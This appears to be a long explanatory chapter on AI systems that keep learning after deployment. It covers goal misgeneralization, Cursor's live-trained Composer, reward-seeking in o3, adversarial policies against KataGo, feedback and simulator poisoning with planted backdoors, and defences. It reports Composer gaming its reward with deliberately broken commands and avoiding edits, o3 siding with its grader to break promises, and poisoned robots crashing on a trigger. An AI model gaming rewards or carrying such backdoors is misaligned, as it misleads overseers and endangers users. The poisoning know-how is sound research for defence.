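They call this goal misgeneralization: in new conditions, the agent earns little reward because it competently pursues something other than what the designers rewarded. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's trajectory $\tau$, the record of what it did. Let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of that record under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ its probability under a mixture of policies chosen without regard to any reward. Goal misgeneralization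 occurs when the test reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

This definition distinguishes an agent that runs past the coin from one that falls into a pit. The probabilities it uses are generally too hard to compute for a large network, so the researchers checked it in a small grid world.

An agent can succeed often without pursuing the intended goal. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin's position changed. A simple program that kept moving and jumping to the right did almost as well, because more than half of the coins were in its way. The trained agent's advantage was 3.63%, which may only mean that it got stuck or died less often.

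When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in the test, and placing it at random in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

A little variation in training isn't always enough, though. In another of Langosco's games, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers instead trained the mouse with cheese placed anywhere in a small region around that corner, it still tended to head for the corner in the test. This tendency persisted until the region was quite large.

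CoinRun generated different obstacles and layouts for every level, so the agent learned to cope with new levels, but it did not learn that the goal was to reach the coin. Domain randomization has the same limit. Suppose a simulated warehouse robot must carry parcels to a loading bay that is always by the north wall. Randomizing friction, lighting and parcel weight will make the robot better at reaching the north wall, but it can learn to look for the bay only if the bay's location also varies.

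*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines how to give more weight in training to the rare levels where the intended goal and a wrong goal require different behaviour. In those levels, agents that scored badly on the intended goal tended to score well on the wrong one. In ordinary levels, where both goals require the same behaviour, nearly all the agents did well regardless of their training, so a test using only ordinary levels would have missed these failures.

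Regret is transfer loss measured in a single level. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and is out of place in one training level in 10,000, and an agent that ignores it misses it half the time in those levels. Ignoring the coin then lowers the average score by 0.0005 points per level, which may be too little to affect ordinary training. Minimax-regret training tries to reduce the largest regret in any level, and regret is 10 points in a level where the agent misses the coin. The designer still has to include a level with the coin out of place.

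If the agent keeps learning after deployment, errors in its critic also matter, because the critic guides updates to the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic in CoinRun had learned different wrong goals. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to a location. Real coins in new places would eventually correct both, but the first updates to the actor would rely on a critic that overrates the wrong place.

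### Learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor, the maker of a code editor, trains a model on the reactions of its users. The model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for displaying it is

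$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets more reward by making a suggestion when $p$ is above 25% and making none when it is below. An alternative is a separate filter that estimates $p$ and hides weak suggestions. An outside programmer found such a filter in GitHub Copilot in 2022. Cursor instead trained the model itself not to produce weak suggestions.

It used a policy gradient method, which changes the model's weights in the direction

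$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ the suggestion and $R$ the reward. The average must be over suggestions from the current model, so after each update Cursor has to deploy the new model to users and collect new data. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and the share that users accepted was 28% higher. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and had far fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. This is an improvement, but a smaller one than the 28% rise alone might suggest. Like Lyft, Cursor reported no comparison with a frozen version, so the benefit of continued learning remains unclear.

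The simplified reward is the same for a one-word suggestion as for a ten-line one, so a model could get five times the reward by splitting one useful edit into five pieces. Cursor's actual reward takes length into account. GitHub met this problem with its own assistant, which it had originally optimized for acceptance. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, a heavy focus on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company therefore began to count the characters that programmers accepted and then kept. This is a better measure because it gives programmers time to change their minds, but they also keep code with mistakes they haven't found.

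### A coding agent that avoided bad marks

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Composer first trains in copies of real coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that this wasn't enough because, although computers are easy to copy, the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate.

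Each training cycle collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from conversations with the current version of Composer. Software turns users' reactions into rewards, and training updates all the weights. The team then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

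Training also exposed two flaws in the reward. One was that the training system discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Training can encourage behaviour it never saw, probably because a policy's probabilities must add up to one. Suppose that on some hard task Composer makes a proper attempt 95% of the time and issues a broken command 5% of the time. Proper attempts usually fail and earn a negative reward, so training makes them less likely. If training halves the ratio of proper attempts to broken commands five times, broken commands make up 63% of the total, even though no update rewarded one. Cursor fixed the flaw by counting broken commands as failures.

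The second flaw was that Composer could avoid a penalty by not writing code. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it learned to ask the user for clarification instead of making risky ones. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. The team noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward, by contrast, deliberately gave a score of zero for making no suggestion, because programmers don't want one at every keystroke.

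Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of cheating more likely but also harder to hide. In a simulator, a model that exploits the reward gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't done. That seems right for an agent that stops editing. It is less convincing for code that works today but has a security flaw that nobody finds until next year, because complaints would come too late to affect training. The argument also assumes, as the team says, that the reward captures what users want. The team noticed the fall in edits because it was tracking edits, and a side effect that no one tracks could last much longer.

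### Missing and late rewards

Composer's broken commands are an example of a more general problem, in which the agent's own actions affect whether anyone records its reward. A monitored Markov decision process describes this mathematically. It adds a monitor to the usual environment, with states and actions of its own. At each step the environment produces a true reward $r_t$, but the agent observes

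$$\hat{r}_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if the monitor reports it} \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bot$ means "no information". The agent should still maximize the true reward, including the part it can't see, minus any cost of monitoring:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_t - c_t\right)\right]$$

The symbol $\bot$ means that the reward is missing, not that it is zero. Suppose a robot tidies rooms and receives +1 for a tidy room and −1 for a breakage, but only in rooms with a camera. With fragile objects, it breaks something 60% of the time, so the true average reward is −0.2 in every room, with or without a camera. If a program records missing rewards as zero, rooms without cameras will appear better, and training will teach the robot to work there. A program that treats those rewards as missing can use the camera rooms to estimate what happens in the others. Its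 best policy may also include paying for an occasional inspection.

If the robot never receives a reward for some kind of room, it can't learn from more experience how well it is doing there. It can only assume that the room resembles others, or assume the worst. Simulation could help because the reward is always available in a simulator. Engineers could train a network in simulation to predict the reward from the robot's sensor readings and use its predictions where real feedback is missing, though the reality gap would affect those predictions too.

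Late rewards are another problem. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work alone for several hours. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work. If Cursor releases a version every five hours and a judgement arrives after two days, the model will have changed about ten times. Training on data from an old version is less reliable and, according to Jackson and colleagues, more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A single judgement on a long task also gives little information about which of several hundred actions was the mistake.

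### What varied training favours

Moving the coin works because pursuing the wrong goal then no longer earns reward, but some wrong goals earn reward wherever the coin is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies one of these, reward-seeking, in language models. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its output, and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one with the intended goal.

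To tell them apart, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. They used documents instead of simply stating the grader's preference in the instructions because a capable model might disbelieve such a statement or recognize a test.

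They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. But the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

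One reason to expect reward-seeking to spread is arithmetic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much one batch of training strengthens a behaviour:

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of attempts that contain the behaviour, the advantage $\bar{A}$ is how much better than average those attempts score, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training method. The developers report that a behaviour's initial frequency and advantage together predicted its spread better than initial frequency alone.

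Suppose that training covers 100 environments equally, and each has a trick that works only there, while seeking reward works in all of them. The model tries each trick in 5% of its attempts in that trick's environment, seeks reward in 5% of its attempts everywhere, and gains equally from both. Each trick then appears in 0.05% of all attempts and reward-seeking in 5%, so a batch strengthens reward-seeking 100 times as much as any one trick. With a single environment, the two would grow equally fast. This example assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the others, which may not be true.

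Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more complete theory of which traits spread during training. The theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

This is a problem for domain randomization, which relies on the same effect. Varying the physics made narrow tricks unreliable, so the robot hand had to learn something that worked with every cube. Varying the coin's position similarly made "go right" unreliable. But pursuing whatever earns reward works wherever the coin is, and Højmark and colleagues argue that broader training may therefore fail to remove reward-seeking. Varying the grader may not help either. If each environment's grader had a different flaw, a model that exploited one particular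 flaw would do badly elsewhere, but a model that first worked out what each grader checked would do well in all of them.

This is a remote concern for most robots in use today. Spot's policy receives 48 numbers about its body and the operator's commands. It gets no information about a grader and has no evident way to represent one, so it can't be reward-seeking by Højmark's definition. It can still learn to slip its feet if slipping raises its measured speed, because that requires only that slipping earned more reward in the past. Composer's exploits may have had the same cause, since they don't show whether the model represented its grader.

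The results matter more for agents that operate software, which are themselves language models, and possibly for robots controlled by large models trained on text about how developers train and test such systems. But the evidence comes from models without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary between kinds of task.

### Can live feedback correct the goal?

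Behdin and colleagues point out that deployment can reveal a mismatch between the task in the simulator and what people want. On this view, continued learning gives a policy a chance to unlearn a wrong goal that it would keep if frozen.

In CoinRun, further learning should correct the agent that runs right if the coins are in random places and it still earns 10 points for each one. It runs into more than half of the coins by accident and misses the rest, so it gets plenty of evidence that the reward comes from the coin, not the wall. But if the operator can't detect coins and rewards the agent for finishing the level, every run to the right earns the full reward, and continued training strengthens the wrong goal. Live feedback also can't correct the goal if the coin is always at the end of the real levels, although the mistake does no harm until the coin moves.

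Some correction may be possible without live reward. In the 2023 CoinRun experiment, a second agent kept learning in the levels with moved coins but never received a reward there, and its developers report that it pursued the coin. It had at least seen levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end.

Composer offers some evidence from a real product. Its simulators could not represent users well, and live training reduced the number of dissatisfied replies. But the improvement was small, and these replies are probably close to the signals that training rewarded, so we can't tell from them whether the agent also improved in ways users didn't notice. The method also relies on users reacting sincerely, so anyone could try to change Composer's behaviour by faking their reactions.

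## Can simulation prepare a learning system for attackers?

Someone who fakes reactions to Composer attacks it through its training. An attacker can also search the finished policy for situations where it fails, without influencing its training. Simulation should help here, because developers can run the same search before deployment.

The board game Go is a good test of this idea because a simulated game follows the same rules as a real match, so there is no reality gap. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source program, learned mainly by playing against itself, which is called self-play, and became much stronger than any human.

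### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network solely to beat KataGo. Researchers call such an opponent an adversarial policy. KataGo's weights stayed fixed while the adversary played against it, learned from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The adversary began with random weights and could not have won a game against the full program, so it first trained against earlier, weaker versions.

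When KataGo played without looking ahead, the first adversary won by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a hand-written rule about passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it learned to exploit a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it.

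Researchers measure KataGo's look-ahead in visits, roughly the number of continuations it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, more than it needs to beat the best humans, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the ring attack. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Even with ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

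The adversary loses to amateur Go players, and training it took only 14% as much computing as training KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Why average strength is not enough

Game theorists measure the worst case by a policy's exploitability, which is how much more an ideal opponent wins against it than against perfect play:

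$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\nu} W(\nu, \pi) - v^*$$

Here $W(\nu,\pi)$ is the win rate of opponent $\nu$ against policy $\pi$, and $v^*$ is the best win rate possible against perfect play. If the players take each colour equally often, $v^*$ is 0.5. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is therefore at least 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5, even though it beats any human who plays normally.

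Self-play does little to correct KataGo's misjudgment of rings, because its opponent misjudges them too. If misjudged rings decide one self-play game in 100,000, learning to handle them improves the win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. But the adversary steers nearly every game toward such a ring.

More self-play can reduce exploitability, at least in small games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, and separate agents trained to exploit saved versions of the program. In a small three-player form of the game, these agents won about 1.0 units per game against an early version of the program and about 0.25 against later ones.

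Training against many different opponents also helps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in the fighting game Street Fighter, most policies trained this way or through other two-player methods were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode. But a newly trained opponent learned to beat each of them more than half the time.

### Three defences for KataGo

KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the attack was under way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence and two others. One was a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the blind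 spot.

The original attacker won 0% of its games against the network trained on ring positions. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the attacker against that network, using 8% of the computing used for the defence, and it won 92%. Both win rates were measured at particular search settings.

| Defence | Attack trained against it | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
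| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

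In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table are variants of the ring, with differences a human player would hardly notice. KataGo had been trained on many examples of captured rings and still had not learned the general idea, which amateurs pick up easily.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that the new ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker in the table won 4% at 4,096 visits. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, states that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy.

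A real attacker can wait until the defence is finished and then train against it. Training protects KataGo from the attacks that its developers simulated and from some similar ones. To find other attacks in advance, the developers have to train attackers as well as defences. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences.

Later work has reduced the weakness but not removed it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines two types of network and lowers the ring attacker's average success from 70.44% to 23.91%. The paper leaves other attack strategies to future research, so its result is not comparable to those of Tseng and colleagues, who trained new attackers against each defence. KataGo was still improving in May 2026, when its developers added experimental support for training transformers. No defence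 appears to have withstood an attacker trained to beat it.

Outside Go, attackers also need to be tuned to their victims. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended agents against 432 versions of one learned attack, each trained with different settings. Settings that worked well against one defence often failed against another. Surviving a few attackers tuned for other policies is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

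### What learning after deployment changes

A frozen policy is easier to attack because an attacker can practise on a copy for months and then use the same trick in every game. A policy that keeps learning might lose a few games and then correct the mistake that the trick exploits.

KataGo's continuing training shows that such repairs work against a known attack. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, after several months of practice on ring positions, a new KataGo network beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without looking ahead. But the repair lasted only until the researchers retrained the attacker, which then won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying to update KataGo as fast as its attackers, who would then have to train against a changing opponent.

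KataGo's developer chose the extra positions, and the rules of Go determined who won each game. Most deployed systems lack this advantage. A system that learns from its users depends on them to report what went well, and they can lie. Tampering with the data or feedback a system learns from is called data poisoning.

Poisoning can also do wider damage than an adversarial policy. The adversarial policy that beats KataGo affects only the games it plays and leaves KataGo unchanged. False feedback can change a learning system's weights, so the harm may reach every user and continue after the attacker has left.

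### How much false feedback is enough?

Suppose a system chooses between two actions and learns from ratings between 0 and 1. Honest ratings average 0.6 for the better action and 0.5 for the worse. An attacker controls a share $s$ of the ratings for each action and always gives the better one 0 and the worse one 1. The system then measures

$$0.6(1-s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5(1-s) + s$$

The two are equal when $0.1(1-s) = s$, which gives $s = 1/11$, or about 9%. Above that share, the system prefers the worse action. If the true difference is $\Delta$, the ranking flips at

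$$s = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}$$

so a difference of 0.01 needs only about 1% false ratings.

Collecting more data does not help if the attacker's share stays the same. With a million ratings, the system only becomes more certain of the wrong ranking. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) proves a general version of this for repeated choices between options, where more data reduces random error but cannot remove the bias caused by tampering.

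Whether false ratings change a decision depends on their share of the ratings for that decision. A system may receive a million ratings a month but only 100 honest ones for each action in some rare situation. Eleven false ratings per action are then enough to reverse its choice there, and they would be almost invisible in the monthly total.

An attacker may need to tamper even less when the system chooses what to try next. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who want a learner to follow a particular policy. In vulnerable tasks, the total tampering required grows more slowly than the number of episodes. An efficient learner soon stops trying actions that look bad, so the attacker has fewer rewards to falsify over time. If the learner tries an action the attacker doesn't want only about 1,000 times in a million episodes, tampering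 with 0.1% of the episodes could be enough.

They also prove that some tasks resist attacks that tamper only a little with the rewards, even when the learner has no special defence. Their theory covers tasks in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose a shop's system assumes that reward changes in a straight line with price, and an attacker wants it to recommend the medium-priced item. The middle item on a straight line can't score higher than both of the others, so no false rewards that follow a straight line can make it look best. The attacker might still be able to promote the cheapest or the most expensive item.

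Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show how to calculate whether a given target is vulnerable. They also applied the calculation to simplified versions of deep reinforcement learning tasks, and the tasks classed as vulnerable were markedly easier to poison. However, the proof covers only the simplified versions.

### Poisoned votes and poisoned simulators

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists research on tampering with rewards, with actions before they take effect, and with the environment's dynamics. It also cites attacks on federated learning, in which many devices contribute to one shared policy. A robot fleet that pools its experience could be attacked in the same way by someone who controlled a few of the robots.

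An ordinary user's votes may be enough to attack a language model that learns from user feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers, and trained small open models on those votes mixed with ordinary feedback. In one experiment, they added 100 poisoned examples about false financial news to 10,000 ordinary ones. The model then chose the false statement in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% before the attack.

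Poisoning 1% of the data had a large effect here, although the example of the two actions needed 9%. This is probably because the ordinary feedback was about other subjects, so the attacker supplied nearly all the feedback on this one. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that unrelated feedback does little to cancel the false signal, and conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

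The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer factual questions in its own words. False claims appeared in only 16% of its answers even when half of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant and appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers after 200 poisoned examples. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who checked only those scores would have missed the attack. Commercial systems may have safeguards that these experiments did not include.

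Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness in the system. Some of the offensive posts repeated text that users had told Tay to repeat, and Microsoft did not publish a full account of how Tay learned, so it is unclear whether users changed Tay's weights or only its immediate replies.

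A policy that never learns after deployment can also be poisoned if somebody tampers with its simulator. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, showed that a malicious simulator can plant a backdoor, which makes a policy behave normally until a chosen signal appears and then take an action of the attacker's choice. The attack did not require observing or changing the rewards. In three simulated control tasks, the signal appeared in 1% of training steps, and the trained policies then took the attacker's chosen action at least 92% of the time when they received the signal. Without the signal, they performed about as well as policies trained without the attack.

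The backdoor also worked on two real robots. One normally waited for another robot at a crossing, but accelerated into it when the signal was present. The other was carrying a ball to a table when it turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. These were demonstrations, so they don't show how often the attack would succeed on hardware.

Domain randomization makes such tampering harder to find, because one more strange variation is easy to miss in a simulator full of them. Rathbun and colleagues know of no existing defence that applies directly. Some methods compare a suspect policy's inputs with clean training data, which a tampered simulator does not supply. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators whose code engineers can inspect, though inspection may also miss the tampering. Further training on real data might weaken a backdoor through forgetting, but it does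 not directly correct the backdoor if the signal that triggers it never appears in those data.

### Limiting the damage

One defence is to replace the average with a statistic that extreme values affect less, such as the median. Suppose honest ratings of the better action are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, and those of the worse action between 0.4 and 0.6. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.5, so a system that compares averages switches to the worse action when 9% of the ratings are false. A system that compares medians doesn't switch until a third are false.

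The median is less useful when users can only vote yes or no, because it shows only which vote is more common. It cannot distinguish an action that pleases 60% of users from one that pleases 90%. The median can also suppress honest minorities. If 5% of a robot fleet works on ice, its reports will look like outliers, although they are the only evidence about ice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends modelling differences between users explicitly, asking for more informative feedback, and choosing rules that are harder to manipulate.

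Operators can also limit the influence of any one source. If one person submits 100 of 1,000 ratings, that is enough to reverse the result in the example above. Allowing only one rating per person would reduce that person's share to about 0.1%. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates a separate reward function for each person who gives feedback and takes the median of each coefficient. An extreme opinion then has no more influence than a moderate one on the same side of the median. The limit fails if one person can easily open 100 accounts.

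Provenance checks verify where each piece of feedback came from, which makes fake accounts harder to use, but they can't show that a verified user is honest. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments in which attackers substantially slowed learning even though the system verified the timestamps on its rewards.

A mathematical guarantee of robustness would be better than a collection of precautions. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops a way to certify robustness against attackers who adjust their tampering as the system learns, and applies it to a model that predicts helpfulness ratings. That model is a weighted sum of features from a fixed network, so the method is far from covering a system that updates all its weights.

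Delaying updates gives the operator time to find false feedback before the policy learns from it. But it also delays honest corrections, and the model then trains on data from an older version of itself, as Composer does when rewards arrive late.

If poison gets through, the operator can roll back to earlier weights, but must also remove the false data from the replay buffer or training set. Otherwise, the next round of training may bring the problem back. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even retraining from scratch fails if unidentified poison remains in the data. Their method removes a backdoor when only some of the poisoned examples are known, and reduces accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods of removing the influence of known poison without retraining and found that their success varied greatly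 with the type of attack.

Rolling back also requires knowing when the tampering began. The simulation-trained policy is the earliest version available and contains no user feedback, so returning to it removes anything users have planted. But it also discards everything the system has learned since, and it keeps any backdoor that came from training in the simulator.

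## How can a policy that keeps learning be tested and constrained?

The simulation-trained policy has one advantage over every later version: engineers had time to test it. The length of a test depends on how rare a failure it has to rule out. If a robot fails in a share $p$ of its episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need a test that a robot with exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

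$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 with one failure. Tests on real robots are usually far shorter. Yu's humanoid climbed stairs in 20 out of 20 trials, which at the same confidence level rules out only failure rates above 14%.

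A frozen policy has to go through 3,000 trials only once. A policy that updates every two hours, roughly as often as Cursor's Tab, has 12 versions a day, and testing each one would take about 36,000 trials a day. If each trial lasted a minute, this would occupy 25 robots around the clock.

A simulator can easily run that many trials, but those trials measure only the failure rate in simulation. Suppose 1% of real episodes involve something the simulator leaves out, such as a loose cable on the floor, and the policy fails in half of them. The real failure rate is then at least 0.5%, even if the policy never fails in simulation.

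A test of the old policy guarantees little about an updated one unless the update is very small. Suppose that in every situation, the new policy picks a different action from the old one with probability at most $\epsilon$. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the failure rate can rise by at most $\epsilon H$. A 20-second episode at fifty decisions a second has 1,000 steps, so guaranteeing a rise of at most 1 in 1,000 requires an $\epsilon$ of at most one in a million. Most small updates would do less harm than this worst case, but the bounds for successive updates add up.

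Developers can also test the learning algorithm instead of each version of the policy. Behdin and colleagues recommend deliberately disturbing a learning system during development, for example by altering its rewards, distorting its observations or making conditions drift. Each simulated deployment then counts as one trial. Showing that fewer than 1 in 100 month-long deployments go wrong would take 299 simulated months without a failure. The simulator would also have to imitate the feedback the system learns from.

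### Learning within limits

Testing is easier if engineers limit what learning can change. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines a limit on dangerous behaviour with a penalty for moving away from the simulation-trained policy.

The limit on danger uses a constrained Markov decision process, which separates the cost of unsafe behaviour from the reward:

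$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $b$ the most cost the designer will accept. If a collision subtracted 10 points from the reward, a policy could still score higher by colliding if the extra speed earned 11 points. With a separate limit, extra reward cannot make up for exceeding $b$. A second critic learns to estimate future cost, much as the ordinary critic estimates future reward.

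The training algorithm compares the current cost with the limit. When the cost is clearly too high, the update only reduces cost, and when it is clearly low enough, the update only increases reward. Near the limit, the update does both. If the direction that increases reward, $g_r$, conflicts with the direction that reduces cost, $g_c$, the algorithm removes the conflicting part:

$$g_r - \frac{g_r \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c \rVert^2}\, g_c$$

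A small enough step along what remains of $g_r$ doesn't increase the cost. The algorithm adjusts $g_c$ in the same way and combines the two.

The policy first trains in widely randomized simulation. The method then runs it there again to measure how strongly each weight $\theta_i$ affects the probability of the actions it chose:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_{\tilde\theta}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

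This is the weight's Fisher importance. During training on the real robot, the method adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \tilde\theta_i)^2$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ denotes the weights learned in simulation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The technique, called elastic weight consolidation, acts like a spring holding each weight near its old value, with stiffer springs for the important weights.

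Suppose the real robot would do better if the sum of two weights rose by 1, and the loss is half the squared shortfall. The first weight has an importance of 10 and the second 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the first weight moves by 0.009 and the second by 0.90, so the robot gets 91% of the change it needs. If both weights had an importance of 10, it would get only 17%. The penalty therefore works best when the network has weights that were largely unused in simulation.

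The penalty can also backfire, because it treats each weight separately. In the earlier step-height example, the policy used $a + b \times \text{roughness}$, and practice on a fairly smooth floor lowered the step on rubble from 15 to 12.7 centimetres. If every roughness from 0 to 1 was equally common in simulation, the penalty treats $a$ as three times as important as $b$. This shifts more of the change onto $b$, which has its largest effect on rubble. For the same improvement on the real floor, the step on rubble then falls to 12.1 centimetres rather than 12.7. A penalty that accounted for pairs of weights would avoid this, but a network with a million weights has about half a trillion pairs.

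### What the limits did on a robot arm

Josifovski and colleagues tested the method on an industrial robot arm. The arm had to move two joints so that its tip reached a target and stayed there, without turning either joint past a safety limit. In simulation, the policy trained on four targets with heavy sensor noise and with joint stiffness and damping that varied a hundredfold. On the real arm, it trained on one target at a time, for 100 episodes each, under a cost limit ten times stricter than in simulation. The experiment compared five strategies using five random seeds.

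| Strategy on the real arm | Limits cost | Penalizes change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | No | No | Reached the joint limits on some targets |
| Reward only | No | No | Slightly more reward, then overshot into the limits and did not recover |
| Reward and penalty | No | Yes | Same problem |
| Reward and cost limit | Yes | No | Met the stricter limit on average, but got worse at other targets |
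| Full method | Yes | Yes | Met the stricter limit on average and kept its skill at other targets |

Only the full method improved on the simulation-trained policy across all four targets combined. The penalty alone did not keep the arm safe, so staying close to a tested policy does not replace a limit on danger. The experiment may exaggerate this, because the reward was negative whenever the arm was away from its target and reaching a joint limit ended the episode. An arm that learned from reward alone could therefore increase its total reward by ending a bad episode early.

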